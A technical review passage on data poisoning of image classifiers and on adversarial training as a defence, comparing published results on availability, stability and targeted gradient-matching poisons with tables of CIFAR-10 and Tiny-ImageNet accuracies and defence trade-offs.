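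GAIRAT looks the most vulnerable to wrong labels. In a hypothetical batch of 100 images, ten have wrong labels that the network has not fitted, 45 are still classified correctly after all ten steps of the attack, and 45 are misclassified after five steps. With $\lambda=-1$, the mislabelled images each get a weight of about 1, those misclassified after five steps get 0.12, and those that resist the attack get almost nothing. The ten mislabelled images then account for 65% of the total weight. TRADES with a high $\beta$ looks the safest, because much of its loss does not involve the labels. Both predictions are inferences from the loss functions, but it would be simple to test them by training with all five objectives on the same label errors.

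The term "adversarial training" also covers methods that have little to do with these objectives. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested one such method against random label changes in network traffic from connected devices. Their classifiers are built from decision trees and learn continuously from a data stream. The defence reapplies the attacker's method to each batch and trains on both versions, rather than searching for a worst-case perturbation.

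When every label was flipped, the Streaming Random Patches classifier scored 5.5% without the defence and 90.6% with it. With no attack, the defence lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. These scores are consistent with a task with two classes, one of which makes up 94.2% of the data. With two classes, flipping a label twice restores it, so the defence would supply correct labels when the attacker has flipped them all and wrong labels when there is no attack. At a more realistic rate of 40% flipped labels, the defence reduced accuracy from 28.6% to 15.3%.

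## When the attacker controls only part of the data

Most of the availability and stability results so far assume that the poisoner altered every training image. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) considers a data owner who can do this before an unauthorised collector copies the images.

The owner loses control of the full training set as soon as the collector adds clean images from elsewhere, and an outsider who contributes files to a scraped dataset never has it. Usually, the owner wants the released images to be useless for training, while the outsider wants to change a few predictions without anyone noticing.

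### Mixing clean images into the stability poison

Tao and colleagues tested their stability poison on partly poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on each set, with the poison and training budgets both at 8/255. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20.

| Share of clean images | Clean images alone | With stability poison | With error-maximising poison |
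|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.90% / 30.65% | 87.49% / 41.51% | 77.71% / 48.33% |
| 20% | 70.99% / 37.99% | 88.30% / 43.66% | 76.94% / 48.23% |
| 40% | 77.11% / 44.95% | 86.46% / 46.98% | 78.54% / 49.68% |
| 60% | 80.33% / 47.17% | 85.29% / 49.20% | 82.46% / 50.15% |
| 80% | 81.60% / 49.78% | 82.72% / 50.56% | 82.03% / 51.21% |

For a data owner, the right comparison is with the clean images alone. Suppose a company has 10,000 clean images and copies 40,000 poisoned ones. It can always leave out the poisoned images, so the poison protects them only if adding them brings no benefit. The mixture reaches 43.66%, compared with 37.99% for the 10,000 clean images alone, so the company does benefit from adding them. Training on 50,000 clean images reaches 50.63%, but the company never had that option.

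By this standard, the stability poison does not protect the data. The poisoned images raised robust accuracy in every mixture, by 5.7 points when 20% of the images were clean and by 0.8 points when 80% were. They also raised natural accuracy, by 17 points when 20% of the images were clean. Tao and colleagues use the same standard but stress that robust accuracy often stays below the level reached with a fully clean dataset, which is an easier test for the poison to meet.

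A saboteur wants to damage a network that would otherwise have had good data, so the fully clean dataset is the better baseline here. Poisoning every image lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 13 points. The loss was 7 points with 20% clean images, 3.7 with 40% and only 0.1 with 80%, so a saboteur who controls a fifth of the data does almost no damage with this poison.

The Gaussian model suggests why a few clean images help so much. In the earlier example with budgets of 0.02, each weak feature's average in the direction of the label after the inner attack is 0.01 on poisoned inputs and $-0.01$ on clean ones. A classifier that relies on weak features therefore makes mistakes on the attacked clean inputs.

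If 20% of the inputs are clean, the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes under attack gives the weak features much less weight. The best classifier that weights all weak features equally has a robust accuracy of about 66%, compared with 15.6% when every input is poisoned and 83.6% when none is. Robust accuracy recovers more slowly on CIFAR-10, where 20% clean images restored a little under half of what was lost.

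### Availability poisons fade even faster

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2025) measured how availability poisons weaken under standard training. Yu and Sakuma compared seven earlier methods with their own, the Parameter Matching Attack (PMA). All used a poison budget of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, except CUDA, which applies random filters to the images and has no directly adjustable budget. The table gives the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is 94.1% after training on clean data.

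| Poison | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| REM | 93.5% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 21.8% |
| L2C | 92.9% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 14.8% |
| Error-maximising (Fowl and colleagues) | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Synthetic linearly separable patterns | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Autoregressive | 93.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 11.8% |
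| CUDA | 92.7% | 91.6% | 88.6% | 18.5% |
| PMA | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

When 20% of the training images are clean, accuracy under the seven earlier poisons rises from at most 22% to at least 86%. This fits the shortcut explanation, because the network has to learn what the subjects look like to classify the clean training images, which also helps it classify clean test images.

The comparison doesn't include networks trained on the clean images alone, so it can't show whether the networks learned anything useful from the poisoned images or only from the clean ones. Either way, a collector with a modest supply of clean images hardly needs adversarial training against these seven poisons.

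### PMA: matching a network trained on wrong labels

Yu and Sakuma argue that earlier methods fail on mixtures of clean and poisoned data because the poisoner's goal conflicts with the victim's training. The victim lowers its loss on the clean images it has, while the poisoner tries to raise the loss on new clean images from the same distribution. PMA steers the victim towards the parameters of a destination model, a network deliberately trained to perform badly, instead of setting a high loss as the goal.

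The owner needs some clean images to stand in for those the collector will add. Starting with two untrained networks, the owner repeats these steps:

1. Train the destination model for one step on the stand-in images with correct labels and on the owner's images with random wrong labels.
2. Train the second network for one step on the same stand-in images and on perturbed versions of the owner's images, all with correct labels.
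3. Change the perturbations, within the poison budget, to bring the second network's parameters closer to those of the destination model.

If $\theta_t$ and $\theta^{\text{des}}_t$ are the parameters of the two networks after $t$ steps, the distance to reduce is

$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_t\|^2}.$$

Dividing by the size of the destination model's latest step keeps the measure useful late in training, when the parameters change little. The released images have correct labels, but training on them should have roughly the same effect as training on mislabeled images.

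PMA seems to pass the stricter test that the stability poison fails. In a version of the attack where the owner knows exactly which clean images the collector will add, standard training reached 57.8% accuracy with 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. That mixture contains 10,000 clean images. Tao and colleagues' PGD-AT network reached 70.99% when trained on 10,000 clean images alone, even though adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy. The training recipes differ, but a 13-point gap in that direction is hard to explain by that difference alone. The collector would probably do better to throw the PMA images away.

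The attack depends on large perturbations and on poisoning a large share of the data. With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 60.2% at a poison budget of 25/255, 78.0% at 16/255 and 90.9% at 8/255. With 20% poisoned, accuracy was 88.4% even at 25/255.

Yu and Sakuma also tested adversarial training against the 25/255 version:

| Share poisoned | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
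| 40% | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| 80% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 100% | 19.4% | 44.9% |

Adversarial training recovered 25.5 points on the fully poisoned set but only two to five on the mixtures. Part of the remaining shortfall arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. Yu and Sakuma's account of the test does not give the training budget. If it was 8/255, clean data would have given about 82 to 85% accuracy, so the poison would account for roughly 20 points of the loss at 80% poisoned and 10 points at 40%. The poison would also be three times as large as the inner attack, and the 2021 guarantee would not apply.

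The test therefore shows that adversarial training is a weak remedy for partial poisons with large perturbations. It provides little evidence about partial poisons at the usual 8/255, because PMA does little damage at that size.

Orthogonal projection, the defence that subtracts linear shortcuts from the images, lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 47.2% when 80% of the data was poisoned. A collector who keeps each source separate can instead train one network per source and discard any source whose network does badly on clean test images. This simpler check worked in every trial because a network trained only on PMA images has very low accuracy. It would be less reliable if the poisoned and clean images arrived already mixed.

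Yu and Sakuma consider 40% a realistic share because a collector would need a lot of extra clean data to dilute the poison further. That assumption is reasonable for the owner of a large, specialised dataset, but not for one person whose photographs make up a tiny part of a scraped dataset.

### Visible stickers on the owner's images

An owner who doesn't mind a visible mark can harm adversarial training without making large changes across the whole image. In a 2023 study of poisoning attacks on adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues put a sticker covering 3% of the pixels in the upper left of each image. They alternated between training a network on the stickered images and changing the sticker to lower the network's loss. An inner attack limited to 8/255 cannot remove the sticker, just as it cannot remove a patch trigger.

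With stickers on every CIFAR-10 training image and a training budget of 8/255, natural accuracy fell from 81.45% to 63.69% and robust accuracy from 50.47% to 38.39%. The effect shrank as the training budget grew. At 16/255, natural accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but it was already just 62.01% on clean data.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding stickers to only part of the training set also reduces natural accuracy. They compare against a network trained on the complete clean set, so the result shows that partial poisoning does some damage, but not that a collector would be better off without the stickered images.

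### Targeted poisoning of adversarial training

An outsider who controls a small share of the data is more likely to succeed with targeted poisoning, which has to change only one prediction. In gradient matching, a leading method, the attacker chooses a target image to be misclassified and computes the gradient that training on it with the wrong label would produce. The attacker then perturbs a few correctly labelled images so that training on them produces a gradient in nearly the same direction. The victim model never trains on the target, but its parameters move almost as if it had trained on the target with the wrong label.

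Poisons made for standard training mostly fail against PGD-AT, because the inner attack changes the poisoned images and therefore their gradients. Zhang and colleagues adapted gradient matching in two ways. They used an adversarially trained reference model, and they chose poisoned images whose loss was already high, in the hope that the inner attack would change them less. For a target $x_t$ and a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, their objective is

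$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\; -\lambda L(\theta,x+p,y)+M\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_t,y_{\text{adv}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+p,y)\big),$$

where $M$ measures the mismatch between the two gradients and $\lambda$ weights the preference for a high loss.

The experiments used ten targets on each dataset, with a poison budget of 16/255 and a training budget of 2/255. An attack succeeded if the network assigned the attacker's chosen label to the unmodified target.

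| Dataset | Share poisoned | Victim | Original gradient matching | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | ResNet-18 | 0% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | VGG-11 | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | ResNet-18 | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | VGG-11 | 0% | 0% |

The results show that adversarial training doesn't rule out targeted poisoning, but the conditions strongly favour the attacker because the poison budget is eight times the training budget. Zhang and colleagues say, without proving it, that changing the label of an unmodified target requires a poison budget above the training budget. They did not run the targeted attack against the usual training budget of 8/255.

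The altered images also all come from one class, so a small share of the training set is a large share of that class. On CIFAR-10, 4% of the training set is 2,000 images, or 40% of the class. On Tiny-ImageNet, 0.5% is all 500 images of a class. Few outsiders could alter that much of a class. They would also have to guess the victim's architecture, because poison made with a ResNet-18 never worked on an unmodified target when the victim was a VGG-11.

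The attacker also has to anticipate the training method. Against standard training on CIFAR-10, the adapted poison succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. However, switching from PGD-AT to FAT, a variant of adversarial training, gave little protection. The attack still succeeded 56.7% of the time, close to its rate against PGD-AT.

Longer training made the network more vulnerable in a test with one target and 1% of the images poisoned. The attack failed in all eight runs after 40 passes through the data, but succeeded in five after 60 and in all eight after 80. Robust overfitting had set in by then, so stopping early may help. A defender who watched only test accuracy would not have noticed the attack, because the poisoned and clean networks had almost identical accuracy curves.

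### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replace the perturbations of ordinary adversarial training with simulated poisoning attacks. Their defence assumes no trusted clean data and no knowledge of the real target. Against gradient matching, it works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and put each one in a poison group with probability $s$. The others become stand-in targets.
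2. Give the stand-in targets a false label for the simulated attack, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Perturb the poison group with five steps of gradient matching against the current network, so that training on it would push the targets towards the false label.
4. Combine the perturbed images and the targets, all with their original labels, and train the network on them.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

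The defender uses the false labels only to create the poison. The training step always uses the original labels for both groups, so the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisoned images beside them. The defender takes only five attack steps, far fewer than the 240 that Geiping and colleagues give the real attacker. But the defender attacks the current network directly, while the real attacker has to work with a reference model.

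With $s=0.75$, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 90% to 0% on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 1% of the images with a budget of 16/255. Natural accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%, and training time rose from 16 minutes to over four hours. Zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

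Geiping and colleagues also checked whether a defence trained on one attack works against others. In the table, the victim trains a new network, fine-tunes an existing one, or retrains only its last layer.

| Real attack | Victim's training | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | New network | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
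| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |

Simulating gradient matching worked about as well as simulating the actual attack, which matters because a defender rarely knows which method an outsider will use. Where possible, the attackers in these tests also adapted by training their reference models with the same defence. A better adaptive attack may still exist, but when Geiping and colleagues also included the simulated poisoning in the attacker's optimisation, the attack became weaker, apparently because the problem was too hard to optimise.

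They compared how the defence and ordinary adversarial training performed against Bullseye Polytope, an attack that moves the poisoned images close to the target in the network's feature space. The victim retrained only the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Natural accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |
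| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.5$ | 70% | 89.83% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.75$ | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 minutes |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped the attack but lowered natural accuracy by 14 points, compared with three for simulated poisons at $s=0.75$. Filtering with spectral signatures did better than either. Filters are well suited to this attack because the poisoned images cluster around the target, and Geiping and colleagues also gave the filter the number of poisoned images. But simulated poisons protected a network trained from scratch against gradient matching much better than the filters did.

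The success of adversarial training here doesn't contradict the 2023 study, which used a training budget of only 2/255. Geiping and colleagues likewise found that attackers could overcome small-budget adversarial training by accounting for its perturbations when making the poison, but this helped the attackers only when the training budget was below the poison budget. For a defender worried about targeted poisoning alone, simulated poisons offer a better trade-off between poisoning resistance and natural accuracy. The comparisons didn't test robust accuracy, so they don't show that simulated poisons can replace PGD-AT where test-time attacks matter.

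### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates depend heavily on which images the attacker wants misclassified. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 plane images, trying each of the nine wrong labels. They used standard training, poisoned 1% of the data and ran each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

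To predict which images are hard to poison, researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images classified correctly most often and 93.83% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least often. The predicted class seems harder to change for images that a network learns early and reliably.

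The score is much better at separating these extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only $-0.144$. It also failed on Tiny-ImageNet, where one set of attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-scoring images and 25.0% on low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned that dataset well enough for the score to be informative.

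Because of this variation, the 62.5% from the 2023 study is a rough figure. It comes from ten targets, and a different ten could have given a quite different rate. The drop from 90% to 0% in Geiping and colleagues' experiment is more reliable because they used the same 20 attack settings with and without the defence. Neither result shows what happens to the easiest targets under adversarial training. An outsider who would accept any misclassification can look for those targets, so a defender should test them separately. An outsider who needs one particular image misclassified may have a much lower chance of success than average.
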